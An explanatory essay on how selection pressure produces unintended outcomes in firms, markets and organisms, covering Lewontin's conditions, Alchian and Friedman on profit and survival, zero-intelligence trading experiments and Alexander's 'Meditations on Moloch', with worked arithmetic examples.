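# How selection pressure produces large-scale outcomes that nobody intended

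## Selection, intention and the difference between them

Selection is change in a population that occurs because some variants survive, grow or attract imitators more than others do. Biologists developed the idea for organisms, but it applies equally to firms, working habits, research methods and computer programs, which also vary and pass on their features. The criterion of success determines which variants last or spread. It is offspring for an organism, profit for a firm and publications for a research method. Selection pressure, or optimisation pressure, is how strongly and persistently a process favours the variants that score higher on that criterion. Such pressure can move a population a long way in a direction that none of its members chose. Economists, biologists and philosophers disagree about how often this happens and how far anyone can predict the result.

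Suppose a firm pays its salespeople a commission on each sale and deducts nothing when customers complain. Some enthusiastic staff believe their own pitch, which overstates what the product does. They sell more than their cautious colleagues, so they earn more, stay longer and rise to run the department. As managers, they hire people who remind them of themselves and, in good faith, base the sales policy on methods that worked for them. After some years the firm routinely misleads its customers, though nobody there decided that it should. This example adapts one in *Unconscious Economics*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, in which the sellers who rise have a "Machiavellian" streak but still choose the policies that seem most reasonable to them.

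### What selection requires

The usual statement of the conditions for selection comes from the biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), who reduced Darwin's argument to three in *The Units of Selection*: individuals differ (variation), the different kinds survive and reproduce at different rates (differential success), and offspring resemble their parents in how well they survive and reproduce (heredity). Lewontin later loosened the heredity condition, so that offspring need only resemble their parents in the trait itself. The philosopher Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, uses a simple case to show why that is enough. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller even if height brings no advantage from then on.

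Lewontin specified no mechanism of heredity, so his argument applies to cultural transmission as well as to genes. It also does not require scarcity. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster. By the same reasoning, firms in a booming market undergo selection if some grow faster than others, even when none go bankrupt.

The conditions are familiar in organisms, but firms and habits can meet them too. Firms vary in their products and routines, some grow faster than others, and their routines reach new branches and new firms through training, written rules, imitation and staff who leave to start rivals. A habit spreads when people who see it copy it more often than they copy the alternatives. In the sales firm, the variants are styles of selling, differential success comes from commission and promotion, and heredity comes from managers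 hiring people like themselves. Heredity is necessary because if managers hired at random and each recruit worked out a style alone, the enthusiasts' success would end with their careers.

The copying can be rough. Godfrey-Smith points out that parent and offspring need only be more alike than individuals picked at random from the two generations. Selection can also act on variation that is not blind, such as methods people invent on purpose. Deaths, however, are only part of the process. A recession that bankrupts careless lenders changes the mix of lenders, but the change goes no further unless newcomers adopt the survivors' practices.

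None of the conditions for selection requires a mind. Lewontin describes test-tube experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and colleagues supplied strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, with an enzyme that copies them. Copying errors produced variants. When the mixture contained a substance that interferes with copying, the original strand took 4.1 minutes to double in number and a resistant variant took 2.0. Without the substance both doubled every minute, so the variant's advantage depended entirely on what was in the tube.

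Selection can also work at two levels at once, in opposite directions. In one mutant of the mould *Aspergillus*, abnormal particles inside the cell crowd out normal ones, but a mould left with only the abnormal kind dies, so the mixture persists. Similarly, misleading sellers may become more common within the sales firm while its customers leave for competitors.

### Intending an act, foreseeing a result, wishing harm

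An enthusiastic salesperson can intend to close a sale without foreseeing what the department will look like in ten years or wishing the customers ill. People easily confuse intention, foresight and ill will because all three would be present in a deliberate fraud.

Foresight is the hardest to place. Invisible-hand explanations account for an orderly social pattern by actions that did not aim at it. In an influential 1978 paper on them, the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit required that the people concerned neither intend nor foresee the pattern. Curren (1987), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*, found this too strict. One trader may correctly foresee the price of beets but have no power to move it, and another may try to push the price to the level it would have reached anyway, with no effect. Curren requires only that no person or group combine the foresight, the effort and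 the power to bring the result about. That seems the better test. A seller who can see where the department is heading but can't stop it may carry some blame for staying, but the outcome is still unintended.

The mistake about harm is more common and has more practical consequences. A 2026 essay, *Optimisation*, contrasts behaviour guided by predictions of its results with behaviour that past results have selected. It discusses the complaint that "the system" is designed to keep people from ever owning a house. It suggests that people who say this are often right that their circumstances work against them, but then overestimate how much design and malice lies behind it, or infer that some group could simply decide to change things. People can also make the opposite error and miss a design that exists. Nozick (1994), in *Invisible-Hand Explanations*, used the term "hidden-hand explanation"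 for cases where events that look accidental turn out to come from a design. For example, a firm that misleads its customers might have a memo ordering staff to do so.

One way to tell the cases apart is to change the circumstances. Behaviour that follows a prediction tends to adapt to keep reaching its goal, while selected behaviour, according to *Optimisation*, tends to carry over badly to conditions unlike those that produced it. If the firm starts paying for customer satisfaction instead of sales, a schemer changes the pitch right away, while a sincere enthusiast goes on overselling, at least until their earnings fall. The distinction is not sharp, as readers objected in comments on the essay, because evolution produced animals that plan, and someone who sets up an art contest is planning to use selection.

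### Three routes from an incentive to behaviour

*Unconscious Economics* distinguishes three ways that incentives take effect. People may work out what is rewarded and do it. They may come to do more of whatever has been rewarded before, without noticing. Or they may not change at all, while those whose ordinary behaviour happens to be rewarded gain money, influence and imitators.

In *Reinforcement and selection*, the social theorist Elster (2015) makes the same distinctions and addresses a puzzle they raise. An action's consequences cannot explain that action, because causes come before effects. But consequences can help explain why a behaviour recurs, because what follows it on one occasion can make it more likely on the next. This sometimes happens through deliberate choice, but often it doesn't. Infants learn to cry because their parents pick them up, and Elster sees no reason to think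 that they first notice the benefit and then cry to obtain it. Laboratory animals learn to press a lever in much the same way, whether the reward comes after a fixed or varying number of presses.

The routes would leave different traces in the sales firm. If staff who were candid last week start exaggerating as soon as the commission is introduced, they have probably chosen to. If each person's pitch shifts gradually in response to successful sales and the praise that follows them, that points to reinforcement. With selection, each person sells as before, and the average changes only through hiring, promotion and departures. The firm could distinguish these cases with records that follow individuals over time, but not with a yearly average for the department.

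Reinforcement and selection require neither bad character nor cunning, which also answers the natural objection that most people have too much integrity to do whatever pays and too little cunning to maximise anything. One reader of *Unconscious Economics* concluded that nobody can have "model-free integrity", because a person has to understand what an incentive rewards to stay clear of what it produces. The essay itself suggests that reinforcement and selection probably matter more than conscious choice, but it offers examples and no measurements, and it concedes that economists have ample evidence of people responding to prices. The balance very likely varies with the setting. Selection has many more chances to change who works there in an organisation where staff turn over every year than in one where they stay for thirty.

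### Patterns that need no selection

Plenty of unintended order involves no selection. The economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, which Ullmann-Margalit used and Curren recounts, starts with 35 white and 35 black residents scattered at random along a line of houses. Each wants only to avoid being in a minority in their neighbourhood, which is their own house and the four on either side. Anyone in a minority moves to the nearest place where they wouldn't be. After two rounds of moves, everyone is satisfied and the line consists of six segregated clusters. The residents produced this pattern by adjusting to each other, and there was no selection because none of them disappeared, multiplied or served as a model for anyone else.

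Nozick calls this an equilibrium process, in which each part adjusts to its local conditions and so changes its neighbours' conditions, and the adjustments add up to a pattern. In a filtering process, something eliminates whatever does not fit a pattern. Ullmann-Margalit makes a similar division. Her "aggregate" explanations show how many separate actions form a pattern, and her "functional-evolutionary" ones account for an institution's persistence by supposing that societies keep the arrangements that serve them well. The standard example is the rain ceremony of the Hopi, a Native American people, which may survive because it brings a scattered group together.

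The two kinds of process can feed each other, since a pattern produced by some people's adjustments may act as a filter on others. Once most sellers in a trade exaggerate, customers learn to discount everything they hear, so a seller who describes a decent product accurately makes it sound poor and starts to lose business.

Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, traced the modern conservative use of the invisible hand against social planners to a failure to separate the two. *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, a survey essay sympathetic to the free market, similarly concedes that markets coordinate what people do through prices, but that a legal system has no obvious equivalent and one that has merely survived may be a dead end. Nozick also insisted that "invisible hand" is a description and does not imply approval. Curren gives the example of frightened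 householders who buy registered handguns and hide them badly. Burglars steal the guns, which gives criminals weapons that the police cannot trace to them. The resulting violence frightens more householders into buying guns, so the cycle sustains itself even though it is of no use to society.

Curren doubted that selection explains many social institutions. Selection needs a range of rivals, and Curren questioned whether the Hopi ceremony had really defeated other ceremonies that bound the group less well. People also reject many arrangements in thought, without trying them. Both points are sound, so anyone who claims selection has to show that rivals existed. Curren's further claim, that the evolutionary part of the explanation explains nothing on its own, is less convincing. Ordinary actions may explain how any single institution arose and why it had the features that let it last. But Nozick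 describes a case in which a pattern arises at random in some societies and a filter eliminates all the societies without it. The filter doesn't explain how any one society came to have the pattern, but it does explain why every remaining society has it. Similarly, each seller's life story explains that seller's style but not why the whole floor sells that way.

The idea of order without a designer is much older than this terminology. Bernard Mandeville, a Dutch physician working in London, argued in the second part of *The Fable of the Bees* (1729) that people learn politeness by imitation and experience over many generations, without understanding its social function. They "fall as it were into these Things spontaneously" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Mandeville*). The best-known wording of the idea comes from the Scottish philosopher Ferguson, who wrote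 in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767) that nations stumble upon establishments that are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". In his example, the first person to claim a field and intend to leave it to heirs did not see that this laid the foundation of civil law.

### How fast one type replaces another

When two types each grow at a steady rate, the arithmetic of selection is short. Suppose type A multiplies by a factor *a* in each period and type B by a factor *b*. The ratio of A to B then changes in each period by *a*/*b*, so that after *t* periods

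ratio at *t* = starting ratio × (*a*/*b*)^*t*

The factors have to be rates per unit of time. Godfrey-Smith imagines two types whose members all split in two, one type after a day and the other after two days. Members of both types have the same number of offspring, but the faster type multiplies by 2 each day and the slower one by about 1.41, so the ratio of the faster type to the slower also grows by a factor of about 1.41 a day.

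A type of firm that makes up 1% of an industry and grows at 5% a year, while its rivals grow at 4%, would take about 480 years to reach half of the total. Its ratio to the rest must rise from 1:99 to 1:1, and each year multiplies that ratio by 1.05/1.04, or about 1.0096, so the time needed is ln 99 / ln 1.0096. Most of the gain would come late, and after 240 years the type would still have only about 9% of the industry. With growth of 10% against 0%, reaching half would take about 48 years.

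Selection can act far faster in biology. At the doubling times in Spiegelman's experiment, a resistant strand that began as 1% of the mixture would reach half in about 26 minutes. Lewontin cites evening primroses in which pollen carrying one version of a gene has an advantage of 2.7 to 1 over pollen carrying the other, enough to cut the weaker version to a tenth of its frequency in 2.3 generations if nothing opposes it. An advantage of one percentage point may be real but never have time to matter, because few industries keep the same technology, laws and customers for 480 years. Drift, the change that comes from chance differences in survival or copying, can also wipe out a rare type long before then.

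### When an outcome is robust

An outcome is robust if it recurs from different starting points, with different participants, and despite chance events or isolated resistance. It is contingent if it depended on particular earlier events that could easily have gone differently. How quickly an outcome arose doesn't show whether it was robust, because selection can rapidly spread a variety that was available only by accident.

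Some defenders of invisible-hand explanations hold that they really account for an outcome's robustness, or resilience, meaning that it would have come about even if its actual cause had been missing. The eighteenth-century Scottish writer John Millar gave an explanation of this form, whether or not it is good history, for the disappearance of slavery from most of Western Europe by the end of the Middle Ages. *Invisible-hand Explanations* (Dayer-Tieffenbach, 2011) recounts his argument. As conquests brought in more slaves, owners had to house them too far away to supervise. Coercion grew expensive, and one owner after another found it cheaper to pay for work. In Millar's telling, this happened without any decision by legislators and while the Church was supporting slavery, since a cleric who freed one slave had to supply two of equal value. The outcome came from the owners' separate choices,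 and selection played little part.

For the sales firm, the corresponding test would be to start again with different recruits, or to put one scrupulous manager in charge for a few years. If the misleading pitch returns each time, it is robust to changes in staff. If the firm keeps the manager's habits after the manager leaves, the original result depended a good deal on who happened to work there.

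People disagree about how much of social life would pass such a test. In 1950 the economist Armen Alchian argued that selection makes outcomes predictable whatever people intend. A more pessimistic view is that competition eventually removes whatever it does not reward, including things that all the competitors value. Sceptics of both views reply that selection explains much less, because of chance, history and poor copying. Others argue that the outcome is decided earlier, by whoever sets the criterion of success, as the firm did when it chose to pay for sales and ignore complaints.

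## The view that selection makes outcomes predictable whatever people intend

Some biologists and economists hold that anyone who knows what decides survival can predict how a population will change, without knowing what its members want. The more familiar examples come from biology, where eyes, wings and jaws evolved without anyone planning them. Around 1950 economists began to apply the same reasoning to firms, and some drew a stronger conclusion than that reasoning supports.

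### Apparent design in biology

A rabbit's legs look made for running, and a fox's jaws for tearing. Before Darwin, most people who thought about this inferred a maker, much as the theologian William Paley inferred a watchmaker from a watch. Darwin proposed instead that a slightly better leg spreads through the population by selection, and later improvements build on it.

The biologist Richard Dawkins illustrated cumulative selection in *The Blind Watchmaker* (1986) with a computer program that searched for a 28-character line from *Hamlet*. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^40 strings of that length, so random typing would practically never produce the line. The program copied a random string many times with occasional errors, kept the copy closest to the line, and repeated the process with that copy. The first run reached the line in 43 generations. Dawkins acknowledged that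 the program had a distant target, which evolution lacks, since in nature each step has to be beneficial when it occurs.

In *An Alien God*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argues that organisms look designed because what a gene does correlates with how many copies of it reach the next generation. Mutation is random but this correlation is not, and even a weak one adds up over a few million years. This also explains features that a single designer would be unlikely to choose. Foxes look built to catch rabbits and rabbits look built to escape them, because the two populations evolve separately. In the human eye, the light-sensitive cells lie behind the nerves, which leaves a blind spot where the nerves pass through. Selection has not corrected this because no single mutation could rearrange the whole retina, and an animal with a half-rebuilt one would be blind.

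The account also rules out some explanations, so evidence can count against it. Yudkowsky repeats a remark by the biologist George Williams that many people think rattlesnakes have rattles for the benefit of humans. Helping humans cannot make a gene for rattles spread. The gene has to leave more copies of itself in snakes, perhaps because large animals avoid treading on a snake that rattles. Amateurs often get such predictions wrong because they ask what would be good for the species, or what a sensible engineer would do.

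However, knowing the criterion of success is not enough to predict every detail of the outcome. Other animals evolved retinas that face the right way. Selection favored better sight in both lineages, and both evolved working eyes, but the layout of the retina depended on something else.

### Firms without foresight

The economic version of this view came out of a dispute about how firms set prices. Textbooks assumed that a firm expands output until one more unit would cost as much to make as it would bring in. In 1939 Robert Hall and Charles Hitch reported that business people instead added up their full costs and applied a rule of thumb. Richard Lester and Fritz Machlup then argued over whether managers think the way the textbooks assumed. Armen Alchian later dismissed both sides as "irrelevant positions", as Levallois recounts in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (2008).

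Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, begins by denying that a firm can follow the rule "maximise profit" when results are uncertain. Suppose one product would earn between $8,000 and $12,000, while another would either lose $40,000 or earn $80,000, with equal chances. The second has the higher average, but half the time it will turn out worse. Because the ranges of possible profit overlap, neither is *the* profit-maximising choice. An owner who goes by the average is in effect deciding that risk doesn't matter. Afterwards, anyone can see which product would have earned more, so "maximum profit" can describe a result even though it can't guide the choice.

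A firm can survive if it takes in more than it spends, but eventually can't if it keeps losing money, whatever reasoning led to the result. Making a profit is a much weaker requirement than making the maximum profit, because a firm only has to do better than its actual competitors. Alchian wrote that "even in a world of stupid men there would still be profits," and compared this to a race that someone wins even if all the runners loaf.

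To show how much selection explains without foresight, Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads. Only one road has petrol stations, so an observer who knows which one can predict that everyone still moving will soon be on it. If the stations move to another road, some travellers who had run out of fuel there can start again, so the traffic moves to that road even though no traveller has changed route.

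The prediction requires enough travellers. With ten roads and thousands of people, somebody will almost certainly take the right one. With only five people, the chance that nobody takes it is 0.9^5, or about 59%, and in that case all traffic stops.

An onlooker might well call the travellers who got through wise. Alchian argued that their surroundings had "adopted" them, meaning that conditions happened to favour what they were already doing, without their having changed to suit those conditions. Similarly, plants seem to grow towards the sunny side of a building because the leaves that happen to get more light grow faster.

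The travellers pass nothing on, though, so the example shows sorting without heredity. In Alchian's account of firms, imitation corresponds to genetic heredity, innovation to mutation and positive profit to natural selection. Managers who cannot calculate the best policy copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a customary markup, a standard accounting ratio or the habit of following a rival's prices. Copying also protects managers, because failure is easier to excuse when they have followed convention. Some innovation is accidental, as when a firm copies a rival badly, prospers partly because of the mistake and is then copied by others.

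Firms also learn by trial and error, but Alchian doubted that this would lead any single firm to its best policy. A firm may have to do worse before it can do better, just as a near-sighted grasshopper on top of one rock may have to climb down before it can reach the top of the whole mound. And where conditions keep changing, a firm can tell whether this year's result was tolerable, but not how it compares with what another policy would have earned.

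### Why the prediction concerns the population

Alchian uses a rise in wages to illustrate this kind of prediction. Suppose two firms each sell $1,000 of goods a day. The first employs eight workers and spends $100 on machinery, and the second employs four workers and spends $500. At a daily wage of $100, both have costs of $900 and make the same profit. If the wage rises to $120, the first firm's costs rise to $1,060 and the second's to $980. The first now loses $60 a day and eventually closes. The average number of workers per firm has fallen from six to four, even though neither owner has adjusted anything.

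If an interviewer asked these owners whether higher wages had changed their methods, they would truthfully say no. Alchian concluded that such questionnaires could not refute the economists' analysis. The prediction is about the mix of firms that survive. It can hold even if no individual firm changes its methods and a particular labour-heavy firm survives because its owner has savings or a lucky contract. The "representative firm" that economists describe is a set of averages and may not match any real firm.

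Levallois reads Alchian's argument as essentially statistical, and closer to physics than to biology. Alchian noted in a footnote that his reasoning resembled that of a physicist, who can predict the pressure of a gas without tracking individual molecules. He added the biological comparison late, at the urging of people who had read an early draft. When the economist Edith Penrose criticised the comparison, Alchian replied in 1953 that his theory did not depend on it.

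That reply is only partly convincing. Biology isn't needed to work out which firms a wage rise will bankrupt. But, as with the careless lenders in a recession, the change goes no further unless new firms copy the survivors, so the theory still needs an equivalent of heredity.

### From surviving to maximising

Friedman (1953), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, used selection to defend treating firms as if they knew their costs and demand and maximised their expected returns. He argued that economists should judge a theory by its predictions, not by the realism of its assumptions, and selection gave a reason to expect this assumption to predict well. Managers may act from habit or at random, but a business that happens to maximise its returns will prosper and expand. The others will lose resources and can survive only if somebody keeps supplying money from outside.

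The economists Alchian and Friedman both wrote about leaves. Alchian compared existing leaves with each other, observing that those in the sun outgrow those in the shade. Friedman compared them with the best possible arrangement, proposing that the leaves on a tree are positioned as if each had sought the most sunlight it could get, given where its neighbours were.

The stronger claim does not follow from the weaker one. Imagine a trade with three firms, which charge markups of 10%, 15% and 20%. The most profitable markup would be 40%, but nobody knows this, and all three firms cover their costs and survive. Then rents rise so that any markup below 12% makes a loss, and the firm charging 10% closes. The average markup goes from 15% to 17.5%. Selection has moved the trade in the direction an economist would predict, but neither surviving firm is close to the most profitable markup.

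To get from there to 40%, a firm has to try it. Conditions then have to stay the same long enough for that firm to outgrow the rest or attract imitators, and, as the economist Sidney Winter objected, the firm has to keep using the same method as it grows. Fierce competition would also suffice if any firm short of the best made a loss, but Alchian called the assumption of perfect competition very implausible. He had also foreseen Friedman's reading. He allowed that his argument might explain why a model of perfectly informed firms predicts well, but warned that relying on this was dangerous. "What really counts is the various actions actually tried", he wrote, because success can come only from among them.

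Friedman's assumption may still be good enough for many purposes. In the markup example, an economist who pretended that the firms maximised profits would have predicted the direction of change correctly. Problems arise when someone uses a practice's survival as evidence that it is efficient.

In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, Manne and Zywicki (2014) suggest that the conservatism and heavy bureaucracy of profitable firms, which look like defects, may help by restraining the biases of the people who work there. They say of these traits that "their very persistence argues strongly for that conclusion." On Alchian's premises, persistence shows only that a firm has covered its costs, including those of its bureaucracy, though the suggestion might be right in particular cases. Profits from a good product could be covering the cost of a wasteful head office. A firm's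 great age doesn't prove much either, because if enough firms start out, a few will last a century by luck.

### Order without selection

Another difficulty is that order can arise without selection, as in Schelling's model of segregation. Two economic works in the spirit of Alchian's show that this can also happen in markets.

In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory*, Becker (1962) asked what would happen to demand if households did not choose sensibly but still could not spend more than they had. Suppose many households each divide $100 at random between bread and other things. At $1 a loaf, a household can buy anything from 0 to 100 loaves, and the average is 50. At $2 a loaf, the limit is 50 and the average is 25. Demand falls when the price rises, as the textbooks predict, because the range of affordable choices shrinks, even though no household has weighed the price or been forced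 out of the market.

An essay on Econlib points out that Becker's argument works only for constraints that directly reduce what people can choose. It also cites a 1962 reply by the economist Israel Kirzner, who argued that a market cannot reach equilibrium if everyone simply accepts the going price, so at least some participants must act with a purpose. Becker's shoppers respond to prices, but his example does not explain where the prices come from.

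*Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders* (Gode and Sunder, 1993) went further and let random traders set the prices. The work began in a course on computer trading that Shyam Sunder taught at Carnegie Mellon University after the stock market crash of 1987. *The Importance of Structural Rationality* (Sunder, 2022) describes a market of six student buyers and six student sellers. Each seller had a private cost for each unit, and each buyer had a private value. They traded in a double auction, in which buyers can post bids and sellers can post asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an asking price. Theory predicted prices between $82 and $86, and the students' prices soon settled in the low eighties.

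The students then wrote trading programs and challenged their teacher to enter one. Sunder and Dhananjay Gode entered a program with a single line of code. A seller asked a random price between its cost and $200, and a buyer bid a random amount between zero and its value. When twelve copies of the program traded, prices varied more than the students' had but moved towards the predicted range. The copies also achieved about 99% of the possible gains from trade, almost the same as the students. Sunder writes that the program had "no maximization, no memory, no learning, no natural selection, and no arbitrage". He and Gode spent months looking for a software error that would explain the result.

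*Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) describes Gode and Sunder's published experiments, which compared business students, programs that traded at random but could not make a loss, and random programs without that limit. Each group traded under five patterns of supply and demand, with four minutes for the students and thirty seconds for the programs. The students and the programs that could not make a loss both came close to 99% efficiency. The programs that could make losses reached about 90% at best, and their prices did not converge.

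The rule against losses cannot explain this by itself. In *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?*, Tubaro (2009) gives an example with five buyers, who value a good at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2, and five sellers, whose costs are 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1. The greatest possible total gain is 15, achieved when the three buyers with the highest values trade with the three sellers with the lowest costs. But if the buyer at 10 trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at 7, and so on, all five pairs trade without a loss and gain only 5 in total, or 33% of the maximum.

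The auction prevents most of this waste because the highest bid and the lowest asking price have priority, and traders who stand to gain a lot tend to make the most attractive random offers. Repeated rounds also help, since Sunder reports that expected efficiency with random traders is 50% if the auction stops after one round, and that further rounds raise the lower bound to 81%.

Small changes to the rules can greatly reduce the efficiency of a market of random traders. In Gode and Sunder's auction, each trade cancelled all outstanding offers, so the remaining traders had to make new ones. In *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* (2011), LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari simulated 500 markets of 200 random traders with this rule and found a mean efficiency of 91.0%. Mean efficiency fell to 49.7% when offers stayed in place until someone accepted them,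 so that each trader had only one chance to act.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, dispute Gode and Sunder's interpretation. Gode and Sunder described the no-loss rule as a budget constraint that the market imposes. But a buyer who values an item at $50 may well have $500, and no market organiser knows or cares what the item is worth to them. A buyer who refuses to pay $60 is therefore using their own judgment. Gjerstad and Shachat also deny that the random traders' prices converge. In their simulations, the typical standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53 for the random traders and 1.74 for a simple program that learned which offers others would accept. For people, it was 1.70.

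They are right on both points, and Sunder comes close to conceding the first in a later account, where Sunder credits the traders with "the judgment to avoid losses". High efficiency required a minimum of self-interest as well as a well-designed auction, and steady prices required some learning. Neither required selection, since no trader went bankrupt, expanded or served as a model for another. To conclude from a market's 99% efficiency that competition has removed the incompetent traders, one would also need evidence that traders entered, left or copied each other, and that the mix of traders changed as a result.

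### Predicting from the criterion of success

Even without Friedman's addition, the view is that anyone who knows the criterion of success can predict the direction in which a population will change, given enough variety and some form of copying. In the sales firm that pays commission and ignores complaints, an observer could predict more overselling from the pay scheme alone, but not when it would happen or where it would end. The observer must also learn the criterion from something other than the list of survivors, because "whatever survived was fit to survive" would be true of any outcome.

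Alchian stated the main condition in the paper's conclusion. How common a practice becomes depends on how likely people are to try it and how likely it is to survive once they do. Suppose that 90 of every 100 new firms use an old method and half of them survive, while 10 use a better method and nine of them survive. The better method's share rises from 10% to about 17%. If the next group of firms copies the survivors in proportion to their numbers, the better method's share among that group's survivors reaches about 26%, and it keeps growing. If each new group instead starts out split 90 to 10, the share among survivors stays at about 17% indefinitely, and the old method remains five times as common.

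People who hold this view therefore assume that differences in survival usually affect outcomes more than differences in what people are inclined to try. They would be wrong if populations with plenty of variety and the same criterion of success regularly moved in different directions, or if changing what people wanted altered the outcome more than changing the criterion of success.

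## The view that competition removes whatever it does not reward

If a population changes in the direction set by its criterion of success, anything that takes effort without improving success by that criterion should become rarer, even if every member values it. The best-known statement of this darker view is Scott Alexander's *Meditations on Moloch* (2014). Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, took the title from a poem by Allen Ginsberg that blames the miseries of civilisation on Moloch, an ancient god of child sacrifice. He uses the god only as a figure of speech. He argues that a system can continue without anyone keeping it going, even when everyone in it hates it, because each person is responding to what the others do.

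### The argument

In general form, the argument has four steps:

1. People, firms or organisms compete on one measure, such as profit or number of offspring.
2. An opportunity arises to do better on that measure by giving up something else of value.
3. Those who take the opportunity prosper, and those who refuse it die out or give in.
4. Once everyone left has taken it, it no longer gives anyone an advantage. The competitors stand roughly where they stood relative to each other, but all of them are worse off.

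The process then starts again with the next thing that somebody can trade away.

Competition can leave the competitors worse off while benefiting their customers. Alexander describes a clothing manufacturer who would like to pay better wages but would lose customers to cheaper rivals. Once every manufacturer has cut wages, none has gained on the others and the workers have lost, but clothes cost buyers less. Whether the result is a loss overall depends on how much weight one gives the buyers.

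The third step is the most doubtful, because it requires that firms that refuse go out of business, not just earn less. In Alchian's account, firms survive as long as they take in more than they spend, so a firm with a good location or loyal customers could keep paying for something its rivals had dropped. The step holds only if competition leaves firms no profit to spare, or if those that refuse grow more slowly than their rivals for long enough that their share of the market dwindles.

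### Rats and fish farms

Only some of Alexander's fourteen examples involve selection. In one of them, the first rats to reach an island have plenty to eat and spend their spare time making art. After a few generations there are ten thousand rats, the most the island can feed, and some of each new generation die. One sect gives up art to spend more time looking for food, and slightly fewer of its members die. Eventually no rat makes art, and any sect that revives it disappears within a few generations. A sect that limited itself to two offspring per couple, or that rationed the island's nuts, would also disappear.

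The example meets Lewontin's three conditions, provided that young rats stay in the sect that raised them. Another of Alexander's cases, the Christian movement Quiverfull, shows what happens when children leave. Its members try to have as many children as possible. Supporters calculate that if they start as 2% of the population and have eight children per couple while everyone else has two, they will make up half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is correct, since their ratio to everyone else would quadruple in each generation. But the supporters also admit that 80% of very religious children leave the church as adults, although they hope to do better. At that rate, on average only 1.6 of a couple's eight children would stay, too few to replace their parents, so the movement would shrink unless it found converts.

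In Alexander's other main example, a thousand companies each run a fish farm on the same lake. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but its waste costs every farm on the lake $1 a month, so when all of them pollute, nobody earns anything. A filter costs $300 a month to run. If every farm runs one, each earns $700. Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off and earns $999, while the others earn $699. They notice and start switching theirs off too. Once 400 farms have done so, Steve earns $600 and the farms still using filters earn $300.

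If *k* farms pollute, each polluter earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and each farm with a filter earns 700 − *k* dollars. An owner who switches off a filter saves $300 and loses $1 to the extra waste, so the owner gains $299 whatever the other owners do. Once more than 300 farms pollute, even the polluters earn less than the $700 each farm earned when everyone used filters.

None of this requires selection. The same thousand owners remain, and any of them could work out that a filter doesn't pay without seeing Steve prosper. Like the residents in Schelling's model, they are adjusting to one another. Selection could play a part if owners copied whoever earned most. It could also eliminate the remaining filters, because once 700 farms have switched theirs off, the rest start to lose money and may close.

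The distinction affects how easily anyone could undo the damage. The fish farmers still want a clean lake, and a rule requiring everyone to use a filter would restore it. On the island, after enough generations, no rat is left who cares about art, so ending the hunger would not immediately bring art back. An agreement on the island would also have to bind every sect that formed later.

Cancer, another of the fourteen, is an especially clear case of selection. A cell that puts its resources into copying itself leaves more descendants than its neighbours, until the body dies. In an arms race, by contrast, the same countries keep spending, though all would gain by stopping together. Families who take second jobs to outbid each other for houses near good schools are in the same position.

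Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a blogger's point-by-point reply, argues with some justification that the essay conflates several problems. For instance, two prisoners who betray each other have not sacrificed some other value to win a competition. The reply is less convincing about cancer. It dismisses the example because cells are not aware of incentives and a rational cell would spare the body it lives in, but selection acts on cells whether or not they are aware of anything.

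### How fast an unrewarded value declines

Suppose that firms making up half of an industry refuse to sell to people who cannot afford the product. Nobody rewards them for this, and it slows their growth to 3% a year, while their rivals grow by 5%. Each year, their size relative to their rivals falls to 1.03/1.05, or about 98.1%, of what it was the year before.

| Years | Scrupulous firms' share of the industry |
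|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 50 | 28% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 150 | 5% |
| 240 | 1% |

The scrupulous firms still grew by 3% a year for 240 years, making them about 1,200 times as large as when they started. They became a marginal part of the industry because other firms grew even faster. On the rats' island, where the total population cannot grow, the same fall in share would reduce 5,000 rats to 100.

If customers paid the scrupulous firms enough extra to cover the cost of their scruples, those firms would grow at 5%, as fast as their rivals, and their share would stop falling. It would stay at 50% if the payments began in the first year, or at 13% if they began in the hundredth. To regain share, the firms would have to grow faster than their rivals. Payments that covered only half the cost would raise their growth to 4% and double the time their share took to fall to 1%, to about 480 years.

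The reward doesn't have to come from anyone who shares the value. A firm that treats its staff well out of kindness may save as much on recruitment as the kindness costs, in which case competition puts no pressure on the firm to stop.

### What holds the process back

Alexander does not claim that competition has already removed everything people care about, and names four things that slow it down.

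Spare resources are one thing that can weaken this pressure. When a dead whale sinks to the sea floor, the first animals to find it have more than they can eat until their numbers catch up with the supply. Alexander thinks that people now live in such a period, which the economist Robin Hanson calls the "dream time", and can devote themselves to art and philosophy without losing out to rivals who don't.

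Physical limits also help, because a slave owner who gave slaves no food or sleep would soon get less work out of them. Alexander, following the historian John Moes, adds that slave owners in the ancient world often found it more profitable to pay slaves and let them buy their freedom, and that the harsher system of the American South was due more to politics than to economics. Nintil disputes this, citing the economic historian Robert Fogel's finding that Southern slavery was efficient. If Fogel was right, the physical limits still allowed a great deal of cruelty.

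Competition may also reward what people value. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia cannot let quality or wages fall too far, or its customers would buy elsewhere and its workers would leave. But competition protects them only as long as the plantation needs them and they know what it is doing. A pesticide might raise the harvest and make customers ill without their finding out why. After a baby boom there might be five applicants for each job, or a machine might replace the pickers. A rare bird that lives on the land has no protection if neither the workers nor the customers care about it.

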